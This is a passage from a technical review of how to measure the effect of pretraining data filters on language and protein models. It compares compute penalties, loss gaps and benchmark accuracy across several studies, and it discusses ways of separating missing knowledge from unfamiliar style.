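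Although the baseline's actual number of steps is known, the denominator uses the number estimated from its final loss, which corrects for a problem with using one run. Training programs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments near the end, which lowers the loss quickly. In these experiments, that happened over the last 10% of steps. The filtered model's final loss benefits from this, but the baseline's loss halfway through training does not, so comparing them directly would make the filtered model look further along than it is. Passing the baseline's final loss through the same curve gives it the same advantage. If the smaller adjustments lower both losses by the same percentage and $s_0$ is small, the effect almost cancels. The published error bars reflect variation between filtered models trained from different random starting points but leave out uncertainty in the baseline.

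Even with perfect measurements, a single run also gives a different slowdown from a series of models. Suppose that the twin's loss of 2.5 consists of a floor of 1.5, 0.5 because the model is too small, and 0.5 because it was trained on too little text, and that the exponents for size and text are both 0.3. In a compute-optimal series, a model with 15 times less compute is smaller and is also trained on less text, so each 0.5 grows to 0.75 and the loss is 3.0. Along a single run, the model's size is fixed, so the loss is 3.0 when the text term alone has doubled to 1.0, which happens about a tenth of the way through the text. The slowdown is therefore 15 across the series and about 10 along the single run. The two methods nearly agree when the gap is small.

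The published ratios are much closer to 1 than the medical results would suggest. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories sorted by topic and removed some of the topics. The filtered models averaged a ratio of 0.78 on the missing topics and 0.96 on the general stories. A story about aliens shares most of its words and grammar with other stories, so a model can predict much of it without having read any stories about aliens. In another test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data and treated that half as general text, so half of the sensitive material stayed in the training set. The average ratio for that filter was 0.85 on the four sensitive subjects.

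### A penalty in percent

Shilov and colleagues used a third form, the compute penalty, in their Wikipedia experiment. It is the percentage of compute that an unfiltered model could save and still match the filtered one:

$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C(L_{\text{filtered}})}{C(L_{\text{unfiltered}})}$$

Like Rathi and Radford, they fitted a power law across model sizes, using models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted separate curves for biology, adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry and the environment) and general knowledge such as history and geography. They then tested two filters at the largest size. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, which contained 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed the articles on adjacent subjects.

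The penalty on biology was 95% for the weak filter and 96% for the strict one. On adjacent subjects, it was 7% and 67%. The strict filter therefore made the model only slightly worse at biology than the weak filter did, but it wasted most of the compute spent on medicine, chemistry and the environment. On general knowledge, the penalties were negative, at -10% and -15%, because the filtered models had extra training on general articles. An unfiltered model would have needed 10% or 15% more compute to match them.

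They also tested selective gradient masking, a training method that steers what a model learns about an unwanted subject into a small set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. Its penalty was 99% on biology, 38% on adjacent subjects and 5% on general knowledge. The 99% figure raises the same doubt as the 7,000-fold slowdown, because it corresponds to 100 times less compute, or an unfiltered model of about 25 million parameters, and the smallest they trained has 34 million. The two filters' biology figures correspond to models of about 50 to 57 million parameters, which is within the range of sizes they trained.

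Shilov and colleagues warn that the high biology penalties do not show that filtering would work equally well for a frontier model, which may learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses.

### Converting between the three

The compute ratio is the inverse of the slowdown, and the penalty is one minus the ratio. A slowdown of 20 corresponds to a ratio of 0.05 and a penalty of 95%. The table below gives the main results in all three forms. Roland and colleagues reported ratios, Shilov and colleagues reported penalties, and Rathi and Radford reported slowdowns. The other figures are calculated from these.

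| Study and filter | Test text | Ratio | Slowdown | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues, stories | Removed topics | 0.78 | 1.3 | 22% |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak | Biology | 0.05 | 20 | 95% |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict | Biology | 0.04 | 25 | 96% |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak | Adjacent subjects | 0.93 | 1.1 | 7% |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict | Adjacent subjects | 0.33 | 3.0 | 67% |
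| Shilov and colleagues, weak | General knowledge | 1.10 | 0.91 | -10% |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict | General knowledge | 1.15 | 0.87 | -15% |
| Rathi and Radford, documents | Medicine | 0.033 | 30 | 96.7% |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | Medicine | 0.00014 | 7,000 | 99.99% |

Percentages are convenient for small effects on the retain domain, but they hide large differences between strong filters. The two medical filters differ by about three percentage points in penalty but by a factor of more than 200 in slowdown. Rounding also matters more for strong filters. A penalty of 95%, rounded to the nearest percent, could be a slowdown of anything from 18 to 22, and 96% anything from 22 to 29. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter might therefore be barely stronger than the weak one on biology, or more than one and a half times as strong.

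The inverse of an average ratio also differs from the average slowdown. If one subject has a ratio of 0.1 and another 0.9, the average ratio is 0.5, and its inverse is a slowdown of 2. But the separate slowdowns are 10 and 1.1, which average about 5.6. The figure of 1.3 for the children's stories is the inverse of an average ratio, so the slowdown may be considerably larger on some topics.

### Why the figures are not comparable across studies

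Results in the same unit don't necessarily measure the same thing. Document filtering has a slowdown of 30 on medicine and 20 to 25 on Wikipedia biology, but this similarity could easily be a coincidence rather than a sign that the filters are about equally strong. The medical models have seven times as many parameters, and the slowdown tends to grow with model size. The medical test also leaves out off-topic tokens, which raises the figure. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers recalibrated the models' output probabilities after training and before measuring loss, to avoid counting superficial errors as missing knowledge.

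The compute ratio also depends on how much relevant text the unfiltered data contains. Each sensitive subject in Roland and colleagues' main experiment was much rarer than medicine was in the medical study's corpus, which keeps the ratio closer to 1 however good the filter is. Roland and colleagues say the ratio makes results comparable across datasets and model sizes, but it can't correct for differences in how much the baseline had the chance to learn. It does correct for nats being harder to gain on some texts than on others, which is useful within a study where every model trains on the same mixture.

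The raw losses would be more useful than any of the converted figures. If a study published the loss and compute of every filtered and unfiltered model, other researchers could fit their own curve, with or without a floor, and see how much the converted figure depended on that choice.

### Counting text instead of compute

A compute-equivalent figure is also easy to misread as a description of the filtered model. Training an unfiltered model with 7,000 times less compute makes it worse at everything, including grammar. The filtered model has the same average loss on medical text as that smaller-compute model, but it writes better English and predicts the ordinary words in medical sentences better. It must therefore predict some medical terms worse. In that respect, the figure may overstate how much medicine the filtered model knows.

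In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues used another conversion that avoids this problem. They trained ordinary models on all of the English text and varying amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve of Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens read. They used the curve to convert any model's Spanish loss into an amount of Spanish text. For instance, they trained a model with selective gradient masking and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, so the method treated them like any other text. That model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the number left unlabelled.

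Because the English text stays the same along the whole curve, the result depends much less on general ability. For a real filter, the same kind of curve could give a rough estimate of how many tokens of hazardous text the filter missed, even if nobody knew which documents they came from. Making the curve would take a lot of compute, since each point needs its own training run, and some of those runs would have to include known amounts of the hazardous text.

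## Does loss reveal a filter's effect in small models?

Most published tests of filters use small models, which do badly on most question benchmarks even when their data is unfiltered. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models scored too low on medical questions to show whether filtering had worked, so they used those questions only on their largest models.

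A filter's effect usually shows up in the loss of models this small, but it is less clear that the difference in loss has much to do with specialised knowledge.

### Why loss changes before accuracy

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question is the option it assigns the highest probability, so its score changes only when a different option becomes the most probable. Suppose the unfiltered twin gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and one of the wrong answers 0.40. If the filtered model gives the correct answer only 0.10, both models get the question wrong and their accuracy is the same. But the filtered model's loss on the correct answer is higher by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, because the probability has halved.

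On nearly every question, a small model may have learned enough to assign the right answer a higher probability than it otherwise would, but not enough to rank it first. It would then score about 25% with or without the filter. Loss on running text has no such threshold, because it falls with any increase in the probability the model assigns to the text.

### How small a difference can each test detect?

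The numbers here are illustrations, not results from a study. A model that guesses on 1,270 questions with four options each will score 25% on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1270}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. If two models guess independently, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.7 points. A filter would then have to lower accuracy by about 3.4 points for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. An unfiltered model that scores 28% has only 3 points to lose, so even a perfect filter could go undetected.

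Loss is much more precise, partly because researchers can compare the twins document by document, which removes most of the variation in difficulty between documents. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats over 5,000 documents, the standard error of the loss gap is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{5000}} \approx 0.003 \text{ nats}$$

A gap of 0.006 nats would reach two standard errors, though it means the filtered model gives the actual tokens only about 0.6% less probability on average. The test would be much less sensitive without pairing. If the losses of individual documents have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and each model is tested on a different set of 5,000 documents, the standard error is 0.01 nats. Pairing can also help with comparisons of accuracy, but not if both models are guessing independently, because they will then get different questions right by chance.

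Although 5,000 documents may contain millions of tokens, the calculation counts documents because tokens in the same document are not independent. If a drug's name never appeared in a model's training data, the model will probably mispredict it several times in an article about the drug, so treating every token as a separate observation would make the standard error far too small.

Neither standard error allows for luck in training. Two models trained on the same data will end up with slightly different losses if they start from different random parameters or read the data in a different order. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the paired differences, $n$ the number of documents, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the loss between runs that differ only in this way, and $k$ the number of runs of each kind. Then, roughly,

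$$\text{SE}(\Delta L) = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{2\tau^2}{k}}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.004 nats and there is one run of each kind, the standard error in the example doubles to about 0.006 nats. More documents would barely reduce it, because most of the uncertainty now comes from training. Three runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to about 0.004 nats.

Accuracy also varies between runs. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 datasets. For some datasets, the standard deviation between runs was up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks.

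### Evidence from other small training runs

*DataDecide* tested whether developers can use small experiments to choose training data for a larger model. It did not study safety filters. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset. They then checked how often the small models' results correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the billion-parameter models higher accuracy on question benchmarks.

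They tried several ways of scoring the small models. On five of the ten main benchmarks, the probability a small model gave to the correct answer was better than its accuracy at identifying the better dataset, and on the other five the two were about equal. The improvement was greatest on two programming benchmarks that were too hard for the small models, where accuracy was nearly useless but the probability of the correct answer identified the better dataset about 80% of the time. Neither measure worked on two maths benchmarks.

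Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked at why such measures help. They defined a benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as how much one model's score fluctuates over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training). They divided both by the average score to make benchmarks with different units comparable. For billion-parameter models on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, the ratio of signal to noise was 9.8 with accuracy and 35.9 with bits per byte on the correct answers. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, switching to bits per byte raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8. When they used 150-million-parameter models to predict which dataset would be better for billion-parameter ones, bits per byte improved the predictions on 90% of the 30 benchmarks.

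These results support using graded measures in small models, but they come from the correct answers to questions, not from running text. *DataDecide* also gives reason for caution about what such measures pick up. Small models were about as good a guide when Magnusson and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the answer options, right and wrong, as when they used the right answer alone. They suggest that this total may show whether a model has been exposed to the subject. Measures that compared the right answer with the wrong ones behaved more like accuracy, and in small models they were no better than accuracy.

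The early signal may therefore come partly from familiarity with a kind of answer rather than an ability to tell which answer is right. A model that has read no medicine will assign lower probability to every drug name, so its loss on medical text will be higher than that of a twin that has read medicine, even if the twin does not know which drug treats which disease. The advantage of the simple probabilities also disappeared as models grew. Once the smaller runs used more than about a tenth of the compute of the billion-parameter runs, accuracy tended to be the better guide.

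A newer, more discouraging result comes from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), which ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web pages and compared the order with their scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.36. A weighted loss on worked solutions to the benchmark problems did no better, at 0.33. The models came from six families, ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and had undergone different kinds of further training, whereas a filtered model and its twin differ only in their data. Loss should therefore be a better guide for twins, but even a precisely measured loss can fail to reflect what a model can do.

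### The protein experiment

The October 2026 protein study by Maiwald and colleagues is the most direct test of whether loss shows a filter's effect first, because they measured loss and two practical skills in models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models.

The unfiltered training data contained 49.5 million proteins. The main filter removed about 435,000 viral proteins, just under 0.9% of the data. A stricter filter also removed proteins that resemble viral ones, for a total of 2.4 million. Every model, whatever its size, trained on about 315 billion tokens, so the small unfiltered models saw as many viral proteins as the large ones.

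The team averaged the loss over each protein, then over 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral test proteins.

The first skill was predicting the effects of mutations. The model ranked mutations of a protein by how well it predicted the altered protein would work, and the score was the rank correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements. The benchmark had 31 sets of measurements for viral proteins and 186 for other proteins.

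The second skill was contact prediction, which means identifying amino acids that are far apart in a protein's chain but touch when it folds. A simple classifier made these predictions from the model's internal activity for 1,403 viral proteins and as many non-viral proteins of similar length. The score is the share of the classifier's most confident predictions that are right.

The table gives the differences between the models trained with the main filter and their unfiltered twins on viral proteins.

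| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No clear drop |
| 35 million | 0.019 | -0.002 | No clear drop |
| 150 million | 0.074 | -0.019 | -1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | -0.068 | -1.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | -0.124 | -2.80 |

(A caption in the paper says that a positive difference in loss means the filtered model did better. This must be a slip, because the paper's plots show the opposite.)

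The rise in loss was statistically significant at every size, and the contact score fell in models with 150 million or more parameters. The drop in the mutation correlation was significant only in the two largest models. At all five sizes, the filtered model's loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of its unfiltered twin's.

The small number of tests explains part of the delay in the mutation results. At 150 million parameters, the published p-value of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 0.017, so a drop of 0.03 could easily have gone unnoticed. But that can't explain the results for the two smallest models, whose correlations changed by no more than 0.002. Those models had little ability for filtering to remove. The gap opened because, between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered models'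 rose by only 0.071.

### Is the effect in the smallest model real?

The 8-million-parameter model's loss rose by 0.006 nats, with a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-35}$. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.0005 nats, so the rise is about 12 standard errors from zero. The test shows that the gap would persist if Maiwald and colleagues tested the same two models on other viral proteins, but not that they would find a gap if they trained the models again. They trained each model only once and acknowledge that this weakens their comparisons between sizes.

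The non-viral proteins give a rough idea of how much the loss can change for reasons unrelated to missing viral knowledge. The largest such change at any model size was 0.008 nats. The 8-million-parameter model's viral gap is smaller than that, so a second pair of models at that size might show no gap. The paper's introduction claims worse performance on viral proteins only from 35 million parameters upward, while its conclusion claims it at every size. The introduction's claim is safer, because the viral gap is more than twice the largest non-viral change at 35 million parameters and about nine times as large at 150 million.

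The team tested whether the changes in loss on non-viral proteins were small enough to ignore, using a limit of 0.02 nats. The gaps on viral proteins in the two smallest models, even if real, are also below that limit, so it would be odd to treat them as important.

The contact scores are another reason not to rely on small p-values from single runs. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models outscored their unfiltered twins by 0.73 percentage points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion, both with p-values below $10^{-7}$. The filter had removed less than 1% of the training data, so the filtered models trained on hardly any more non-viral proteins. They may have had more capacity left for these proteins, but luck in training is at least as plausible an explanation. If luck can produce a difference of 0.7 points, the 1.58-point drop on viral proteins at 150 million parameters is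 weaker evidence of the filter's effect than its p-value suggests. The larger drop at 3 billion would be harder to explain by luck.

The obvious remedy is to train each model several times. Roland and colleagues did this three times at each size below 2 billion parameters, but only once at 2 billion and above, where runs take a lot of compute. Measuring the gap at several checkpoints of the same run takes less compute. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with one billion parameters each, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks that varied most between runs were largely those that fluctuated most near the end of a single run. So the fluctuation within one run can give a rough idea of the noise between runs, although its checkpoints share the same starting point, so their measurements could all be wrong in the same direction.

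Maiwald and colleagues have checkpoint data of this kind for their larger models. At 650 million parameters, they compared the twins every 25,000 training steps on a bigger set of 7,668 viral proteins. The gap grew at every checkpoint, from 0.038 nats at the first to 0.107 at the last, while the difference on non-viral proteins never exceeded 0.003. Noise is very unlikely to produce this pattern. Training stopped at less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2 models, and the gap was still growing, so longer training would probably have made it larger.

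### Does the gap grow with model size?

In the protein study, the gap in nats grew with each increase in model size. The two text studies with the widest range of sizes, by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, also found that filtering had a stronger effect in larger models, measured in compute-equivalent units.

Glarou and Jaggi found a clear effect in their smallest model, and it stayed roughly level rather than growing in larger ones. Because accuracy can stay near chance in small models, they measured task loss, the negative log-probability a model gives to the correct answer to a question. Their filter raised the average task loss on four medical benchmarks by 1.39 in models with 113 million parameters, 1.24 at 224 million, 1.37 at 521 million and 1.27 at about 1 billion.

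This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies, because a constant gap in raw loss can still correspond to a growing slowdown in compute. The type of test may also matter, since answers to exam questions aren't running text. Still, anyone who claims that filters become stronger with model size should state the unit in which they measure strength.

Model size also affects whether loss can distinguish one filter from another. In the protein models, the stricter filter removed more than five times as many proteins as the main filter. At 8 and 35 million parameters, it raised viral loss by less than 0.001 nats more than the main filter did, and the difference was not significant. The difference grew to 0.012 nats at 150 million parameters, 0.036 at 650 million and 0.086 at 3 billion.

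### What a small model has learned about a subject

Roland and colleagues speculate about why the gap grows with model size. They suggest that a small model gets better at predicting virology papers mainly by learning general patterns, such as grammar, common words and the usual layout of a scientific paper. The filtered model can learn these from its remaining training text, so it does almost as well as its unfiltered twin. In their account, a larger model also learns virology itself, but it can't do so if the filter has removed the text that teaches it, so the gap widens.

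The protein results fit this account well. The 8-million-parameter unfiltered model trained on every viral protein in the training data, yet it predicted new ones hardly better than a model trained on none. Almost all of its ability to predict viral proteins could have come from training on non-viral ones. Lack of exposure can't be the reason, because the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. Lack of exposure is harder to rule out in the text studies, because the smaller models also trained on less text.

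From the smallest to the largest model, the filtered models' mutation scores improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models' on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on non-viral ones. Most of what the larger models gained on viral proteins therefore seems to have depended on viral data.

Like the task-loss results, the effect of filtering medicine shows up in smaller models, probably because medical text is so common on the web. But a large gap in a small model may come mostly from basic medical vocabulary. Suppose the unfiltered twin has learned that "patients" often comes before "with" and that "mg" follows a number, while the filtered model has not. These words occur in almost every clinical article, so they could produce a clear gap in loss even if neither model knew a single correct dose. The gap would show that the filter had kept medical text out of the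 training data, but it would be very little evidence of whether the filter could keep a larger model from learning the doses.

A very small gap is also hard to interpret, because either the filter may be missing hazardous text or the model may be too small to learn the subject from any data. The developer can check by training another model of the same size with a much more aggressive filter, even though that filter will also remove a lot of harmless text. If that gap is tiny too, no reasonable filter could have shown much effect at that size, and the developer needs a larger model. In the protein study, removing every viral protein raised the smallest model's loss by only 0.006 nats, so a filter that removed half of them would have been indistinguishable from one that removed them all.

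Small models might also make a leaky filter look better than it is, as Shilov and colleagues warned. The filters Rathi and Radford tested missed some medical text but still became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, so leaks had not reversed the trend by that size. The largest filtered models in these studies are the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and the rest have about 5 billion parameters or fewer. Roland and colleagues say they have not verified that the trend continues at frontier scale.

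## Does a higher loss mean missing knowledge or unfamiliar style?

A filter that removes medical documents removes medical facts, along with most of the medical vocabulary and many of the sentences written in the style of a research paper. A model trained on the filtered data may therefore predict a medical article badly for reasons that have little to do with missing medical knowledge.

A model may have a high loss on a clinical trial sentence for several reasons. In the invented example "Participants with type 2 diabetes received metformin (95% CI 0.8–1.4)", the model may give "metformin" a low probability because it hasn't learned that the drug treats diabetes, or because the word was so rare in its training data that it can't assemble it from its tokens. It may also give a low probability to "95% CI", the usual abbreviation for a confidence interval, because its training data included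 few scientific papers. It could have learned that abbreviation just as well from a paper on crop yields. The average loss combines all these effects, but only the missing fact about metformin matters much to someone who wants medical help from the model.

### Where the extra loss can come from

Vocabulary is hard to classify as knowledge or style, since knowing a subject's words is a small part of knowing the subject. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of filtered and unfiltered models. With the larger filtered models, these classifiers separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as they did with the unfiltered ones, but they did worse at separating tokens in neurology papers from tokens in infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model mainly distinguishes tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. If so,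 the model largely treats medical words as a single unfamiliar group, and some of its extra loss on them would appear in any text full of words it had rarely seen.

Genre matters because the medical studies trained their models on educational web pages and tested them on journal articles. Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model's training data contained many journal articles. But the unfiltered model's data probably contained more text that resembles them, because a medical filter removes web pages that quote medical abstracts or summarise trials.

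The text that replaces the removed documents also changes the loss, usually lowering it for the filtered model. In the billion-parameter models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, filtering raised the loss on PubMed by 0.21 nats and lowered it on general web text by 0.02. If the replacement text helped just as much with the ordinary words in PubMed articles, the removal alone raised the PubMed loss by about 0.23 nats. The correction is small here, but it would grow with the amount of text that the filter removes.

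Finally, the filtering method can raise the loss directly, which explains Rathi and Radford's warning that loss is "privileged" by loss masking. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the probabilities of all the others. Under loss masking, a medical word that the classifier catches never counts as the token that came next, so training keeps lowering its probability and almost never raises it. The word still appears in the model's context, so the model could learn something about where "insulin" fits and still give it a probability of one in a million, a loss of 13.8 nats.

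Token removal leaves the model with almost no training on the medical words that the placeholders replaced, so it may also mispredict the text that follows those words in the test articles.

These effects can't explain everything that Rathi and Radford saw. When their largest filtered models answered health questions, they used medical words prompted by the question, but nearly always wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. That looks like missing knowledge, though it doesn't show how much of the loss gap came from it.

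### Evo 2 and the missing twin

Both explanations assume that filtering raised the model's loss, which can only be checked against an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Evo 2, an open-weight language model for genomes, has no such counterpart. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, but a high perplexity on one of those genomes wouldn't by itself show that the filter had worked. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well the model would have performed without filtering. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have had nearly as high a perplexity on those genomes.

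Biological sequences can be hard for a model to predict even when its training data hasn't been filtered. *N-gram analysis of 970 microbial organisms reveals presence of biological language models* describes much simpler models, which predict each amino acid in a protein from the three before it. One such model, built from the proteins of the gut bacterium *Shigella flexneri*, had a perplexity of 15.3 on those same proteins. On the proteins of 969 other microbes, its perplexity ranged from 15.6 to 29.5. Among close relatives of *Shigella*, it rose in proportion to their evolutionary distance. The full range is equivalent to about 0.65 nats of loss, all from differences between organisms.

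The top of that range is also above 20, the perplexity of a model that had learned nothing and gave each of the 20 standard amino acids an equal chance. The *Shigella* model did worse than that on some organisms because it had learned the amino acid patterns of one bacterium and applied them where they didn't hold. A language model trained on web pages can make the same kind of mistake with journal articles.

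A filtered model's loss can be misleading without a matching unfiltered model for comparison, because an evaluator cannot tell how much of the loss came from the filter. For example, the largest unfiltered protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained had a loss of 1.05 nats on retroviruses and 1.64 on the viral family it predicted next best. That difference of 0.59 nats, which arose without any filtering, is more than three times the main filter's average effect on viral proteins at that model size, 0.173 nats.

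Ranking the viral families by the filtered model's loss could even put the families least affected by filtering at the top. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering tended to do the most damage to families that the unfiltered model predicted well. The rank correlation between unfiltered loss and damage was about -0.5 in the two largest models. They measured the unfiltered loss on one half of each family's test proteins and the damage on the other half, because noise in a shared set could by itself have produced a correlation. A family with a very high loss may be one that models learn poorly with or without the filter.

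When a full-size twin costs too much, the developer can train a small pair of models on the same two datasets. This gives a real loss gap, but only at the smaller size. The developer can also compare the filtered model's loss, in bits per byte, with that of someone else's unfiltered model. Those two models will differ in much more than the filter, so this comparison needs a further control.

### Text that shares the style but not the subject

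The most direct control is harmless text of the same genre. For a set of hazardous virology papers, this could be harmless papers of similar length from the same journals and years. The researchers should convert both sets with the same software, since a program that scrambles tables or equations makes a text harder to predict. They should also compare the same sections of the papers, because abstracts use technical terms much more densely than discussion sections do. If a test compares hazardous abstracts with harmless full articles, a difference in loss could come from the hazardous content or from the type of section.

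Roland and colleagues applied the same idea to the training data by giving every model general arXiv papers converted in the same way as the sensitive ones. Without this step, the filtered models would have had little chance to learn how such papers handle citations, headings and mathematical notation. The unfiltered model would have learned this from the sensitive papers, and its advantage would have looked like knowledge of virology or nuclear physics.

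This control reduces the difference in exposure but does not remove it. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, every model read 160 million tokens of general papers. The unfiltered model also read about 120 million tokens of papers on the three sensitive scientific subjects, so it saw about 75% more academic writing than the model trained without any of the sensitive subjects. The match is also looser for the virology papers, which did not come from arXiv, because a model learns little about the layout of a biomedical article from physics preprints. Harmless biomedical papers from Europe PMC would have been a closer match.

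Style and knowledge partly overlap for Lisp code, the fourth subject, because a model unfamiliar with Lisp's nested brackets lacks some of the skill that the filter is meant to remove.

Protein sequences mostly avoid the confusion between missing knowledge and unfamiliar style. Viral and non-viral proteins use the same 20 amino acids, and a protein has no headings or citations. So when Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering raised the loss on viral proteins, unknown words and formatting could not explain the increase. A viral family may still have recurring patterns that act somewhat like a style. But in the two largest models, the filtered versions also became worse at predicting the effects of mutations, so they had lost more than familiarity with those patterns. The study is therefore good evidence that missing content can produce a loss gap by itself, but it doesn't show how much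 style contributes to the gap in English text.

### Subtracting the gap on matched text

With matched papers available, researchers can subtract the loss gap on the harmless ones from the gap on the hazardous ones. Economists call this a difference in differences:

$$D = \left(L^{\text{haz}}_{\text{filtered}} - L^{\text{haz}}_{\text{unfiltered}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{match}}_{\text{filtered}} - L^{\text{match}}_{\text{unfiltered}}\right)$$

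The superscript "haz" stands for the hazardous papers and "match" for the harmless papers matched to them. The following losses are invented:

| Test text | Unfiltered twin | Filtered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers | 2.50 | 2.80 | 0.30 |
| Harmless papers from the same journals | 2.40 | 2.62 | 0.22 |
| Difference in differences | | | 0.08 |

The filtered model has a higher loss on both sets, and most of the gap on the hazardous papers also appears on papers with no hazardous content. Only 0.08 nats of the gap are specific to the hazardous subject. Subtracting the rest reduces the filtered model's perplexity disadvantage from 35% to about 8%.

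The subtraction assumes that if the filter had removed only style and no hazardous knowledge, the gap would be the same on both sets of papers. That is plausible when the two sets differ only in subject, but it fails if the hazardous papers contain more of whatever is unfamiliar to the filtered model, for example if they have longer methods sections. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the gaps on passages that carry no subject matter, such as funding statements and descriptions of statistical tests. If those gaps differ between the two sets, the sets are poorly matched.

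Subtraction also increases the relative uncertainty. If each gap has an independent standard error of 0.01 nats, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.014 nats. That is 18% of the remaining 0.08 nats, while the error on the original gap was 3% of 0.30 nats. A study that reports a difference in differences therefore needs more test documents and training runs than one that reports the plain gap.

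The same formula would also be a reasonable, if rough, way to examine a released model that has no true twin. Someone else's unfiltered model can take the twin's place, with all losses measured in bits per byte. If that model is better than the filtered one at everything, its general advantage appears in both brackets and mostly cancels. But its training data may have contained more papers on one subject than on another, and that difference would not cancel.

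### When the neighbouring subject loses knowledge too

The filter may also have removed knowledge that helps the model predict the harmless papers. Papers from the same journals are usually about neighbouring subjects, and a filter aimed at hazardous virology will also remove some ordinary virology. Part of the 0.22-nat gap on the harmless papers would then come from missing knowledge. The subtraction treats all of it as style, so the estimate of 0.08 nats would be too low. If 0.12 of the 0.22 nats came from missing knowledge and 0.10 from style, missing knowledge would account for 0.20 nats of the gap on the hazardous papers.

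Glarou and Jaggi's smallest models are an extreme case because their loss rose more on biology abstracts than on PubMed. With biology as the matched text, the difference in differences is negative, at -0.29 times the PubMed gap. Taken literally, this means the medical filter's effect specific to medicine was negative.

The results on questions were very different. In the same models, filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 1.39 nats for medicine, 0.49 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. The models therefore seem to have lost real knowledge of biology, so the increase in loss on biology text is a poor measure of the effect of style alone. But the increase for medicine was almost three times that for biology on questions and somewhat smaller than that for biology on running text. Missing knowledge alone seems unlikely to explain both results. One likely explanation is that much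 of the increase on running text comes from features that PubMed articles and biology abstracts share, such as technical vocabulary and scientific prose.

Two comparison texts give a range instead of a single doubtful estimate. One should be close to the hazardous subject, and the other should have the same format but a distant subject, such as papers on bird migration from the same publisher. Suppose the gap is 0.30 nats on the hazardous text, 0.22 on the close text and 0.05 on the bird papers. Subtracting the bird papers' gap from 0.30 leaves 0.25, which is probably too high because those papers don't share the specialised vocabulary of virology. Subtracting the close text's gap leaves 0.08, which is probably too low. The missing hazardous knowledge therefore likely accounts for between 0.08 and 0.25 nats. If that range is too wide to be useful, text from intermediate subjects can narrow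 it.

A version of this could be done with Glarou and Jaggi's test sets, which include abstracts from both arXiv and bioRxiv. The gap on arXiv abstracts shows roughly how much of the biology gap comes from abstracts in general. They also split bioRxiv by subject. When they added their suppression method to the filter, the loss rose more on the subjects closest to medicine than on the rest of biology. Formatting can't explain that difference, because all the bioRxiv abstracts come from the same server, but vocabulary still could.

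### Adapting the models to the genre

Another way to separate style from knowledge is to train both models briefly on text of the relevant genre and measure the gap in loss again. A small sample of journal articles can teach a model their conventions, which recur in every article, but it leaves out nearly all the facts about a subject, because most of them appear in only a few articles. If the gap shrinks quickly and then levels off, the initial drop probably came from learning style and common vocabulary, and the remaining gap is a better measure of missing knowledge.

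For a hazardous subject, the adaptation text should be harmless papers from the same journals. Training on the hazardous papers would teach the model some of what the filter kept from it, which would be dangerous and also spoil the test.

Glarou and Jaggi trained their models further on PubMed articles to test how firmly a filter keeps medical knowledge out, but one result also bears directly on whether a higher loss means missing knowledge or unfamiliar style. About 0.1 million tokens of PubMed text lowered the filtered billion-parameter model's PubMed loss to that of its unfiltered counterpart, which had no further training on PubMed. That is roughly the length of one novel, whereas the model was originally trained on about 20 billion tokens.

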